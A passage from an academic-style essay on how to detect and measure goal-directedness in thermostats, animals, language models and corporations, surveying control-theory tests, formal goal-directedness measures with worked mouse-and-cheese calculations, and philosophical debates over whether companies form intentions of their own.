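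The close match between action and disturbance is also weak evidence of how the system works inside. Powers's example is a bird whose eyes are fixed in its head. When an insect crosses its view, the bird turns its head through almost exactly the angle the insect has moved. Geometry requires this of any system that keeps the image in the same place on the retina. For the same reason, the thermostat and the owner with the wood stove could produce identical temperature records.

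### What looks like control but isn't

Many things return to their usual state without controlling it. A ball in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a push. Under gentle, steady pressure, it settles slightly up the side, much as a controlled variable settles slightly away from its reference value. But gravity and the shape of the bowl explain where the ball stops, so the prediction in step 3 should include them, which leaves no resistance to explain. The ball also has no sensor to block. A toilet tank, the opening example of feedback control in *The Things We Do*, has a float that follows the water level and works the valve. If someone holds the float up after a flush, the tank doesn't refill.

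In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) consider the return to a stable state too permissive a test of agency, because a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable behaviour. Like the enactivists, they look for norms that the system generates for itself, which would exclude both the thermostat and the flame. The standard for a control tendency is lower. A thermostat meets it, but a candle flame that straightens after a draught does not, unless someone finds a pathway by which the flame senses and corrects its own shape.

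Statistical mean reversion can occur without any force pulling the variable back. Suppose a shop's weekly sales vary by chance around a steady average, and each week's deviation has a correlation of 0.3 with the next week's. After a week that is 10 sales above average, the next will typically be only 3 above. This drop is expected because the first week was unusually good, though it can look as if something pushed sales back down. Researchers can distinguish control from mean reversion by imposing a disturbance at random times and keeping it in place. If a new competitor takes 10 sales a week and the shop does nothing, average sales fall by 10. If the shop controls its sales with a gain of 9, they fall by 1. Researchers who ask whether firms steer their debt towards a target face the same problem.

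The loss of some members can make a population look as if it is controlling something. In a hypothetical region, bakeries charge between $2 and $6 a loaf, spread evenly over that range, and never change their prices, so the average is $4. When flour becomes more expensive, every bakery that charges less than $3.50 closes, and the average rises to $4.75. The industry appears to have raised its prices to protect its profits, but the average rose only because the cheapest bakeries closed. Researchers can distinguish this effect from control by following each bakery through the disturbance, including the ones that close.

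### Is the purpose of a system what it does?

Stafford Beer, a British cybernetician and management consultant, is known for the maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does. Ashby had similarly described cybernetics as a way of asking about a thing "what does it do?" rather than what it is.

The maxim is a useful correction to official statements of purpose. Someone who relied on Wells Fargo's rules would have expected its dismissals to end the opening of unauthorised accounts, while someone who followed Beer would have looked at what the branches produced year after year under the rising sales goals and expected the practice to continue.

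Taken literally, though, the maxim counts every side effect as a goal. A furnace that warms a house also hums and gives off carbon dioxide, but if the owner muffles the hum, the furnace does not run harder to restore it. Powers made this point about Wiener's diagram of a control system. He thought the arrow labelled "output" should have been labelled "irrelevant side effects". Effects that do not feed back into the system matter only to the people who observe or use it.

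In Powers's four-bar experiment, the stick's correlation with the bars the subject was not controlling ranged from 0 to 0.8, while its correlation with the controlled bar was normally below 0.1. An observer who looked for the bar that most clearly followed the subject's hand would probably have picked the wrong one. The maxim also cannot account for failure, since it implies that a torpedo that missed its target had missing as its purpose. It is more accurate to look for a system's goals among the variables it protects against disturbance.

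Even then, an observer can mistake a means for a goal. If someone partly closes the furnace's gas valve, the thermostat keeps the furnace on for longer and gas consumption climbs back towards its old level, so the system appears to control gas consumption. But if the owner lights a wood fire near the thermostat, gas consumption falls and nothing restores it, because the system burns gas only to keep the sensor at 20 degrees, and the fire is already doing that.

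The equivalent experiment at Wells Fargo would have been to give branches an easier way to meet their sales goals and see whether staff still opened unauthorised accounts. If they stopped, the accounts were a means of meeting the goals. A regulator who banned the accounts but left the goals in place should then expect some employees to look for another way to meet them.

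## Can goal-directedness be measured objectively?

Powers's test checks a guess about a single variable. Computer scientists have tried to find a more general measure, a number for how well the assumption that a system serves a given goal explains or predicts its behaviour. If any competent observer would get the same number from the same system, it could help settle arguments about companies and video feeds that the philosophical accounts leave open.

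### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's stances into a contest between two kinds of description. A device description is a rule that gives the system's next output from its inputs and past outputs. An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best available action towards it. The method starts with even odds and applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, which here reduces to

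P(agent | behaviour) = *A* / (*A* + *D*).

*A* is the average probability of the observed behaviour under the agent descriptions, and *D* is the average under the device descriptions.

The test used an object moving around a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device descriptions, the object's moves depended only on the square in front of it and its own last move. In the agent descriptions, it headed for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. When the object went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent descriptions made its path more than 900 times as probable as the device descriptions did. When it ran in circles or turned at every wall, the device descriptions fit much better. The rule "turn when there is a wall ahead" covers everything the wall-follower does, so an onlooker doesn't need to suppose that it wants to avoid walls.

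Whether an object is classed as an agent or a device depends on which descriptions the observer allows. In one run, the object set off towards one balloon and then changed course for another. If an agent had to keep a single goal, the device descriptions fitted better. When agents were allowed to switch goals, the agent descriptions fitted the same moves far better. An object that moved at random was classed as a device with 92 per cent probability, although neither kind of description predicted its moves well. Orseau and colleagues accept that the question is relative to the observer. They regard the thermostat as a borderline case, because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

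McGregor and colleagues proved that for any behaviour without randomness, some combination of goal and beliefs makes it the only optimal behaviour. For example, an observer can always suppose that the system believes any departure from what it actually does would permanently ruin its chances of reaching its goal. Optimality alone therefore cannot distinguish agents from devices. This approach is still informative if it excludes such contrived goals or gives them very little weight, but then the result depends partly on the observer's choice of goals.

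### Changing what actions do

A record of behaviour can also make an accidental effect look purposeful. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) give the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. It stops the water as well as a plug would, but it would be the same size even if the pipe were wider. They define agents as systems that would change their policy, the rule by which they choose actions, if their actions affected the world differently.

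One example is a mouse on the middle of three icy squares. When it steps left or right, it goes that way with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so stepping right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and stepping left with probability 0.30. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips three times out of four, these two probabilities swap. A mouse that has learned about the change and wants the cheese will then start stepping left. If it keeps stepping right, it is probably acting only from habit.

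The method can also separate means from ends. If the experimenter hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, a mouse that wants only cheese will stop adjusting to the ice. It controlled its position only to get cheese, just as a thermostat turns on the gas only to warm its sensor.

A thermostat fails this test even though it passes Powers's. If someone replaces the furnace with a cooler, the thermostat will switch the cooler on whenever the room is cold and make the room colder. Kenton and colleagues add that its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. They say the same of most programs that learn from rewards, because the finished program is fixed but the training process would have produced a different one if the environment had been different.

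This test usefully separates a bare control tendency from something closer to an intention, because an agent in this sense changes its method when the method stops working. But the test needs experiments that the system can notice and learn from, and the proof that it works assumes that agents always choose optimally. It also wrongly merges a person and a robot into one agent when they share a goal. A learning program in which one part acts and another rates the actions counts as two agents if the observer lists every variable, but as one if the list is coarser. Kenton and colleagues consider both descriptions accurate.

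### The mouse calculation

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a graded measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, which is how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than chance does. In the paper's example, a piece of cheese is equally likely to be to the left or right of a mouse. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and moves towards it with probability 0.8. The supposed goal gives a payoff of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

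1. Score a prediction by chance. An observer with no idea what the mouse will do gives each direction a probability of 1/2. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, so it is ln(1/2) = −0.69 on every move. Perfect prediction would score 0.
2. Turn the goal into predictions. The goal does not specify how good the mouse is at pursuing it. So for each possible level of success, the method takes the most random behaviour that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything else about the mouse. This is where "maximum entropy" comes from. Here it gives P(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β), where β is how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. At β = 0 the mouse might as well toss a coin.
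3. Find the β that predicts this mouse best. The formula gives 0.8 when e^2β = 4, so β = ln 2. The predicted average payoff is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, which matches the mouse's own.
4. Score the goal-based prediction. On average it gets 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.
5. Subtract the chance score: −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the goal predicts every move, so the result is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. The same steps give the other values in this table.

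| Probability of moving towards the cheese | Average payoff | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 0 | −1 | 0.69 |

A mouse that succeeds 80 per cent of the time scores little more than a quarter of the maximum, because the score measures evidence of a goal, not the success rate. On average, each of its moves favours the goal over chance as an explanation by a factor of about 1.2, so after 20 moves the odds are typically about 47 to 1, compared with about a million to 1 for a mouse that never misses. In the last row, a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always gets it, since the position of the cheese predicts both equally well. MacDermott and colleagues suggest adding a minus sign if an observer wants to distinguish the two.

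The units of payoff provably make no difference to the score. Payoffs of 2 and −2 describe the same preference as 1 and −1, and if the payoffs double, the best β halves, so the predictions and the score of 0.19 stay the same. A simpler method would put the payoffs straight into the formula with β fixed at 1. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, doubling the payoffs would then improve the prediction's score from −0.13 to −0.018, so the mouse would seem more motivated even though its behavior hadn't changed.

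They also proved that a system always scores zero for an outcome it cannot affect. If the supposed goal is sunshine, for example, moving left and moving right have the same expected payoff, so assuming that goal predicts the system's moves no better than a coin toss.

A further result is that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, its goal-directedness score is at least as high for the nearer one. A high score for an outcome therefore doesn't show that the outcome is the system's final goal, since it may only be a means to that goal.

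In a small simulated grid with a cliff and gusts of wind, the score fell towards zero as the researchers made more of the moves random. It also fell when they enlarged the target area, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. When the goal is unknown, researchers can search a set of possible goals for the one that best predicts the system's behaviour. This might help someone who suspects that a recommender is shaping its users' preferences but doesn't know in what direction.

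A high goal-directedness score does not show that a system has intentions. A thermostat should score close to the maximum, because the goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees predicts almost perfectly when the thermostat switches the heating on and off.

### Missing cheese, grain and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure can be objective. If the grid contains no cheese, no move is better than any other, so a mouse that searches desperately gets the same score as one that wanders about. They grant that MacDermott's score would be zero in this case, but point out that zero would also be the highest score any mouse could get.

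MacDermott and colleagues rightly treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, rather than evidence that there is none. This suggests putting the cheese back on some of the trials, where the mouse that searches should find it more often than the one that wanders. The same reasoning supports testing any system in more than one situation, much as Powers had to disturb a bar to find out whether anyone was controlling it.

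A harder problem is grain, meaning how specifically to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food, or cheese now but not tomorrow. Adding a condition to a goal always produces another goal, and the mouse's recorded behavior may fit both. If every piece in an experiment was cheddar, "get cheese" and "get cheddar" both score 0.69 for a mouse that never misses.

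An experimenter can separate these two goals. Suppose she uses brie on half the trials, and the mouse runs to the cheddar every time but moves at random when the cheese is brie. By MacDermott's method, "get cheddar" now scores 0.35 and "get cheese" only 0.13. Experiments can decide between two goals once someone thinks of a situation in which they would lead to different behaviour. They cannot exclude every finer goal, because there is always some condition that no trial has varied. The same limit applies to people, but we usually still say that someone who orders the same lunch every day wants lunch.

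The score also depends on which options the observer counts as available. If the observer decides that the mouse could also have gone up or down, and neither leads to cheese, chance gives each direction a probability of 1/4. The perfect mouse's score then doubles to 1.39, although its behaviour hasn't changed. MacDermott and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the goal can be any function of a system's own actions, so every system without randomness gets the maximum score. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes is therefore uninformative.

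Rajcic and Søgaard then add a second mouse. Each can smell the cheese and watch the other, and if they are competing, the best move for one depends on what the other will do. When one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. MacDermott's calculation assumes a single agent in an environment with no other strategic agents. Game theory can handle several agents, but it requires assumptions about what each knows of the others, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

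This objection matters most for the systems at issue here, because Toshiba's divisions, TikTok's viewers and Schwartz all adjusted to the system they were part of. Still, something that is hard to compute may be real, and Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that failure to measure a thing is not evidence of its absence. A researcher can hold one side fixed and score the other, for example by running a recommender on simulated viewers whose habits never change. That score is reliable only while real viewers keep those habits. The researcher can instead score both sides together as one system, but this makes sense only if treating them as a whole gives better predictions than treating them separately.

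### Willingness and ability

A low score may mean that a system does not pursue a goal, or only that it is bad at it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated the two by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (achievable result − random result).

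In one task, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement is off by about 10 per cent, so repeated measurements help. The researchers asked each model only to estimate a block's height, then used its errors to work out how tall a tower it would build if it were equally careful in the full task. Suppose that random towers average 15 centimetres, that a model's accuracy would allow 17, and that it builds 16. Its score is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5. A less accurate model that also builds 16 scores 1 if its accuracy would allow only 16.

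The study tested eight models in spring 2025, all since superseded. Most fell clearly short of full goal-directedness on this task. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger job than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and went ahead without them. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a stable property of each model. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results but did not make it fully goal-directed.

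Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this approach could in theory handle cases in which a system lacks the ability to pursue a goal, such as when a stone takes the mouse's place. But the result can still depend on how the observer divides the task into parts, because a model may use its full abilities on one division but not on another. The score also measures only how well the model pursues the goal in its instructions. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short, so a model that measures each block only once may be pursuing that goal well.

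### Looking inside

Some researchers look for goals in a system's internal states. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, reasoned that a system must plan ahead when its rewards come at only a few points, and needs to do so much less when they come at every step. They trained versions of Meta's language model LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems, giving some versions feedback on only one word or word-fragment in each text and others feedback on every one. A classifier that read the models' internal activity could distinguish the two kinds of training, even in models trained on a different set of problems. This shows that the training leaves a recognisable trace, but it is an assumption that the trace amounts to goal-directedness.

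Rajcic and Søgaard object that two systems can pursue the same goal through different internal arrangements. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then used classifiers to predict a network's task from its weights (the numbers it had learned). The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against looking for goals inside a system, because a network's activity can be readable even when its raw weights are not.

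A more recent study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), had more success with internal activity. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate simulated grids to a goal square. From the model's internal activity, they decoded a rough map of its position and the goal's, as well as plans several moves long. The model's moves broadly fitted this map. Observers can therefore compare a move with the model's map, and an apparent wrong turn may be a sensible step towards the goal's position on that map. This method addresses whether a system represents an outcome more directly than any behavioural score does, though a decoder can also pick up information that the model does not use.

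The behavioural half of the study shows that a high success rate can hide a distraction. Some grids contained a key but no door for it to open. The model reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of these runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of them, and three-quarters of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes the Functional Intentionality Test, which Chiappetta and Mahari designed with regulation in mind and based on American case law and philosophical writing about intent. One part of the test grades how stable a system's purpose is. At the lowest level, the system only reacts. At the second, it can restate a goal but is easily redirected, and at the third, it keeps the goal within a single context or for a short time. Resistance to redirection is close to the commitment that Bratman considered essential to intention, so this test bears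 more directly on intention than a prediction score does.

Most of the experiments described here took place in toy settings. Orseau, MacDermott and Arghal used grids, and Everitt used simulated blocks. Kenton and colleagues worked through diagrams of systems whose structure they already knew. Xu and Rivera went furthest beyond toy settings, using a general language model and ordinary maths problems, but they measured the effects of training rather than what a model does in use. Viewing histories alone would not be enough to apply MacDermott's measure to a video feed, because it requires trying out other policies in the same environment. TikTok's engineers could do that, but outside researchers usually cannot.

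### Relative to what?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues make the most general case against an absolute measure in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025). They argue that any measurement of agency depends on a reference frame, a set of choices the observer makes beforehand, and they examine four common conditions of agency in turn.

- A boundary. Niels Bohr's example was a person holding a stick, which an observer may count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
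- Being the source of one's actions. Kenton's method can find an agent with one list of variables and none with another.
- A goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can pass for one that has 20 degrees as its goal, and a rock might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
- Adapting to circumstances. A program that always gives the same answer to the same input is adaptive if any change of output counts, and fixed if only a change in its rule counts.

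Biehl and Virgo (2022) had already built such relativity into a definition. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, they define an agent as a system together with a consistent interpretation of its internal states as beliefs and its outputs as the best actions given those beliefs.

Abel and colleagues are right that an observer has to choose a frame, but their claim that the choice is arbitrary does not follow. They offer no formal proof, and they themselves suggest that observers could choose frames by how well they predict or explain. Some frames are clearly better than others by that standard. For example, assuming that a rock wants to convince people adds nothing to what physics already predicts about it.

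Speed also depends on a frame of reference. A seated train passenger is motionless relative to her seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, but this does not make speed useless or a matter of opinion. The comparison makes goal-directedness look somewhat more precise than it is, because physicists have an exact rule for converting speeds between frames, while Abel and colleagues leave even the mathematical definition of an agent's frame to later work.

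These measures are therefore relative to a model, but they can still be useful. Once the options, payoffs and records are fixed, the mouse scores 0.19 whoever does the calculation. Comparisons are informative within one frame, such as the one between cheddar and cheese, but mostly not across frames. For example, a score for TikTok based on hours watched could not show that it is more goal-directed than Toshiba, scored on quarterly profit. Even Rajcic and Søgaard allow that the measures can be useful in suitable settings, as long as researchers state their assumptions.

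The greater danger is choosing which goals and options to consider after seeing the behaviour, because some goal will then always fit. A researcher who wants to know whether a company pursues profit or size should name both goals in advance, list the decisions open to the company, and look for cases where the two goals would lead to different decisions. Suppose profit keeps predicting those decisions better than size does, including decisions she had not seen when she set up the comparison. Then even people who disagree about what an intention is have the same reason to expect the company to choose profit next time.

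## Do corporations form intentions of their own?

If profit consistently predicts a company's decisions, the company itself may intend to make a profit, or the people who run it may intend this on its behalf. Its decisions would look much the same either way, so philosophers who think companies can have intentions of their own rely more on how companies reach decisions than on what they do.

### Individual votes and corporate acts

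In 1979 the American philosopher Peter French argued that companies literally have intentions, because each has an internal decision structure. This consists of an organisation chart and a set of rules, usually based on the company's policies, for which decisions count as the company's. French imagined three Gulf Oil executives who read their subordinates' reports and vote for the company to join a uranium cartel. He argued that their vote is also Gulf Oil's act of joining the cartel, because they hold the right positions and follow company policy.

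French built on Davidson's idea that one action can have several descriptions, and that a person's reason may explain it under only one of them. If one executive votes for the cartel to please her boss, that explains her vote but not why Gulf Oil joined. For French, the company's reason comes from the policies and reports behind the decision. It might combine a policy of seeking higher profits with a belief that the cartel would raise prices. If the executives had used their positions to do something company policy forbade, the result would not have been an intentional act of the company.

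This explains how people distinguish a company's acts from its employees' private ones, but it doesn't show that the company intends anything. The rules of football credit a goal to the whole club, even though only one player kicked the ball. French's rules are similarly compatible with the view that only the executives have intentions. A stronger argument needs a case in which the company's view differs from the views of the people who form it.

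### The discursive dilemma

Christian List and Philip Pettit found such a case in the way groups vote. Suppose a board of three directors has to decide whether to build a factory. They agree that the company should build it only if there will be enough demand for the product (P) and the company can afford the factory (Q). Anna accepts both, Ben accepts only P, and Carla accepts only Q.

| | P: enough demand | Q: affordable | P and Q: build |
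|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent, but the majority's views contradict one another. A board that adopted all of them would hold that there is enough demand, that the company can afford the factory, and that these are not both true. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, calls this the discursive dilemma. A group that follows its members' majority on every issue cannot be certain that its views will be rational.

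If each director decided P and Q by tossing a coin, 6 of the 64 possible combinations of views would produce this contradiction, or about 9 per cent. Real directors read the same papers and talk to one another, so the true figure could be quite different. They also tend to settle these questions at different meetings. A board might accept the demand forecast in March and the budget in June, then discover in September that most of its members oppose the factory.

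A cleverer way of counting votes would not solve the problem. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting procedure can meet four conditions at once, which Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, sets out. For this board, the proof is short:

1. The procedure has to work for any consistent set of views that each director might hold, including those in the table.
2. It gives every director's vote equal weight, so only the number of votes matters.
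3. It decides each proposition by the votes on that proposition alone, and uses the same rule for all of them. P, Q and "P and Q are not both true" each have two votes in favour and one against, so the board must accept all three or reject all three.
4. The board's views have to be complete and consistent. Accepting all three produces the contradiction in the table. Rejecting all three means holding that P is false, that Q is false and that both are true, which is another contradiction.

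To stay consistent, a board must therefore give up one of the other conditions. It could let the chair decide everything, which gives up equal weight. A premise-based procedure gives up the third condition instead. The directors vote only on P and Q, and the board accepts whatever follows from the results. Both premises pass, so the company builds the factory, although two of the three directors think it should not.

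Under a conclusion-based procedure, the directors vote only on whether to build, and the company does not build. This is quicker, but the board then needs another rule to settle whether it thinks the problem is demand or money. The same three directors' opinions have led to opposite decisions, so those opinions alone do not determine the company's view.

A board that votes on each premise separately can even approve a factory that all its directors oppose. Suppose there is a third premise, that the company can get planning permission, and each of the three directors rejects a different premise. Every premise then passes by two votes to one, so the board approves the factory.

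Groups can also resolve the conflict by discussion. In a procedure Pettit describes, the members vote on each issue as it arises and check the result against their earlier votes. If there is a contradiction, they discuss which vote to abandon. Anna, Ben and Carla could give up the vote on affordability, the vote on demand or the vote against the factory. The votes don't determine which one to give up, so the members have to make a further choice together.

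### Why List and Pettit are realists

List and Pettit count something as an agent if it has representations of how things are, motivations about how things should be, and a capacity to act on its surroundings when the two don't match. Pettit counts a simple robot that scans a table for fallen bottles and sets them upright as an agent, because it adjusts to bottles of different shapes, sizes and positions. He doesn't count a sunflower that turns to follow the sun, because it copes with too little variation. This standard for agency is lower than the standard for intention, which also requires commitment to an outcome or plan.

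To show how a company meets the standard, he contrasts it with strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. The strangers act together and share a goal, but there is no definite answer to what the group would have done if there had been a life raft, or if the child had been on a crumbling cliff. An observer could only guess what such helpful people might think of. A company has procedures for working out what to do in new situations, and these can survive a change of personnel.

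A company's members make it work by going along with what it requires of them and letting others do the same. They need not do so willingly, since a worker may take a job to avoid starving. But unlike bees in a hive, they know they are playing a part in what the group does.

They go along with the group's "voice", meaning the decisions and statements they treat as authoritative. Suppose a spokesperson with the authority to speak for a company announces that it intends to build a factory. Her announcement creates that intention, rather than reporting one that already existed, because the staff will now act on it.

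According to Pettit, this also allows a company to commit itself. A person who doesn't do what she said she intended can claim that she was wrong about her own mind or has changed it. A company cannot make the first excuse, because the intention came from its own authorised statement. It can give up the second by making a pledge, if the rewards of being trustworthy are large enough to keep the intention in place. A ten-year supply contract is a plausible example. The argument shows that companies can make the kind of commitment that intentions involve, but not how reliably they keep it.

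List and Pettit are realists because they think group attitudes are more than a figure of speech and are needed to explain what certain groups do. They compare a company's members to the neurons in a brain. A person can keep a belief while the activity of her neurons changes, and it would be hopeless to explain her behaviour neuron by neuron. They argue that a company can likewise keep to a plan while its members and their opinions change. Pettit also relies on Dennett's view that anything people can successfully interpret as an agent is one. Moen notes that List is more cautious and regards successful interpretation as good evidence of agency.

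Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, asks how such an agent could begin. The members have to commit to reasoning as a group, but it is hard to see how they could do this together unless they were already an agent. The beach example suggests an answer. People can act jointly without forming a group agent, so a company's founders can set up its procedures as individuals who share a plan. The company becomes an agent once those procedures govern what its members do.

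### Whose body and whose intention?

The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez made the best-known attack on French's view in 1983. He argued that an act originates with an agent only if the agent brings it about by directly moving its own body. A company has no body to move. If it pollutes a river, somebody who works there opened the valve. Velasquez concluded that a company's members are always causally responsible for what it does.

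Velasquez later argued that the case for separate corporate agents rests on a mistake about wholes and parts. A company may have properties that none of its members has, but this does not make it something separate from all of them together. For example, a crowd can surround a building, which nobody in it can do alone, but the crowd is still only people. Velasquez also thought that a real intention has to cause behaviour in the way a person's intention does. In his view, people who say that a company intends something are ascribing only an as-if intention to it.

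Pettit can accept that an employee intentionally opened the valve, since his own account requires members to act knowingly. The employee's intention does not rule out one belonging to the company, because people often carry out their intentions through other people's bodies. A paralysed woman who asks a nurse to open a window intends it to be open, although the nurse opens it. Velasquez could reply that the woman at least moved her own lips to ask. But a person also speaks for a board when it gives instructions, and the dispute is about whether that person's speech can express the company's intention. Velasquez's argument shows that companies cannot act without people, which defenders of corporate intentions do not deny.

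His point about wholes and parts is stronger. A difference between the board's view and its directors' views is not enough to show that there is a further agent. The board's view must also affect what happens next, for example because the staff use it to decide what to do and the directors treat it as settled at later meetings.

Calling a corporate intention only "as-if" is less convincing if the intention guides later decisions. A resolution to build a factory guides the choice of site, contractor and loan whether or not any outsider describes it. By contrast, when a rival finds it convenient to say that a company "wants" to destroy him, the intention may exist only in his description. Velasquez's remaining option is to argue that intending requires consciousness.

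### Contributions without a further agent

Kirk Ludwig, a philosopher of action, gives a more precise account of group action that does not require corporate agents. He accepts that people do things together. "Anna, Ben and Carla moved the piano" is true if each contributed to the same event, and it does not imply a fourth mover. They did it intentionally if each intended to do their part in a shared plan. He thinks institutional action requires nothing more, though some of the contributions are less obvious. For example, when a lawyer signs a contract for a company, her signature binds it because other people accept her in that role.

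Ludwig argues that groups are not agents because they perform no primitive actions of their own. A primitive action, such as raising an arm, is one that an agent performs directly rather than by doing something else. Ludwig holds that every action depends on some primitive action, and that groups do everything through their members. He concludes that, strictly speaking, groups do not act at all. He allows that it is sensible to call companies agents, as long as people treat this as a manner of speaking.

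Ludwig's analysis works well for the strangers on the beach, but it explains less about organisations that outlast their members. Suppose a company issues a 30-year bond, and everyone who took part in the decision has left by the time the bond falls due. The clerk who makes the final payment never shared a plan with them. Ludwig can say that she intends to do whatever her job requires, and that the job exists because people accept the arrangement. That is true, but what her job requires today depends on what the company committed itself to 30 years ago. We still have to mention the company's decision to explain why she is paying this sum to these people.

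Ludwig therefore has a good case that a company contains nothing beyond people, their relations and the things they use. Explanations may still need to refer to the company's decisions, however. List and Pettit can also reject his premise about primitive actions, because their definition requires only that an agent can affect its surroundings, which a company can do through its members.

### Useful fictions

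A third group of critics treats corporate agency as a useful fiction. Moen describes several uses for it. It can be shorthand for the members' views. It can also make a decision by an authorised person or committee seem more important or legitimate, as in Thomas Hobbes's account of the state. And theorists can use it to simplify their models, as international relations scholars do when they treat each of two countries as a single player deciding whether to cut defence spending.

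Moen accepts the discursive dilemma but denies that it gives a group a mind of its own. He holds, as List and Pettit do, that people should ascribe no more mentality to a system than they need to explain its behaviour. He argues that the members' own choices explain the group's decisions, even when majority views conflict.

Members can control the result by controlling the agenda. If Ben chairs the board and wants to prevent the factory, he can put only the final question to a vote, and it will fail by two to one. Members can also vote strategically. Suppose Anna and Carla vote sincerely under the premise-based procedure. Ben thinks there is enough demand but doesn't want the factory, so he votes against P. The premise fails, and the company does not build. Social choice theorists have proved that every non-dictatorial decision procedure with three or more possible outcomes can be manipulated.

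Moen concludes that what the members care about determines the result, whichever procedure they use. If Ben and Carla care most about the factory, they can stop it by voting against the premises or against the conclusion. If each cares most about getting the board to endorse the premise that he or she accepts, the board will approve the factory. Under the premise-based procedure, they vote sincerely. Under the conclusion-based procedure, they vote to build, because a board that approves the factory has to accept both premises. Few directors seem likely to approve an expensive factory just to get the board to endorse their view of demand. The motive is more plausible in a court, where the reasons for one decision can affect later cases.

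Strategic voting can even give a group a false belief that none of its members holds. Suppose all three directors think there is enough demand, but Ben and Carla vote against P because they oppose the factory. The board then rejects a forecast that every director believes. Moen argues that the directors' motives easily explain this result, which we can't explain if we treat the company as a single rational agent. He therefore thinks that even the fiction has limited use. In another paper, he denies that ascribing agency to groups helps to predict and explain their behavior.

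Pettit replies briefly that his account of group agency leaves the members ultimately in charge. This shows that his view is compatible with strategic voting, but it does not answer Moen's claim that the company's own attitudes are unnecessary once the members' motives are known.

A better reply is that those motives are often hard to know in advance. If the company builds the factory, Moen can say that Ben cared most about having his view of demand accepted, and if it doesn't, that Ben cared most about stopping the factory. Moen is inferring Ben's motives from the result, much as an observer can always find some goal that a device's behaviour serves. To predict the vote, Moen would need separate evidence of what Ben wants.

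Strategic voting also requires foresight. When Ben approves the demand forecast in March, he may not know that anyone will propose a factory in September. By then the forecast is part of the sales plan, and the company has shown it to its bank. Ben can try to reopen the question, but doing so will take time and hurt the company's credibility. The board's earlier decision restricts what he can do, even though he would vote differently if he could start again.

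This suggests a way to test Moen's view against Pettit's. Researchers could look for cases where a company's recorded commitments conflict with its directors' current preferences. If directors usually rewrite the record to suit themselves, the company's supposed view explains little. If they usually follow the record, or openly reverse it when they get new evidence, the company's view explains something that their current preferences do not. The voting theorems cannot settle this because they show only what members could do.

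Moen's example of a false belief is also a weaker objection than it seems. A smoker may know the evidence about cancer and still persuade himself that he is safe. His friends explain this by his desire to keep smoking and do not conclude that he has no beliefs. Still, groups are more vulnerable to this kind of failure, because the people who supply their information can have reasons to distort it.

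### Synchronised individuals

Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, draws on evolutionary anthropology to criticize List and Pettit. She argues that logic and everyday ways of speaking cannot establish that collective agents exist, and that the best scientific account of cooperation does not need them. That account comes from the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who compared chimpanzees with human children. Wild chimpanzees coordinate their movements when they hunt monkeys, but each tries to seize the catch for itself, which suggests that they have no common goal. According to Tomasello, early humans came to form joint goals with partners they knew, and later developed norms that let strangers in much larger groups cooperate without making arrangements in person.

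Spiegel treats a group's norms as the result of combining individual intentions under some rule. If some hunters want to catch hares and others want antelopes, and they cannot do both, they need a way to decide. In egalitarian groups, this is often a majority vote. On her account, the individuals synchronise with one another without forming a further agent.

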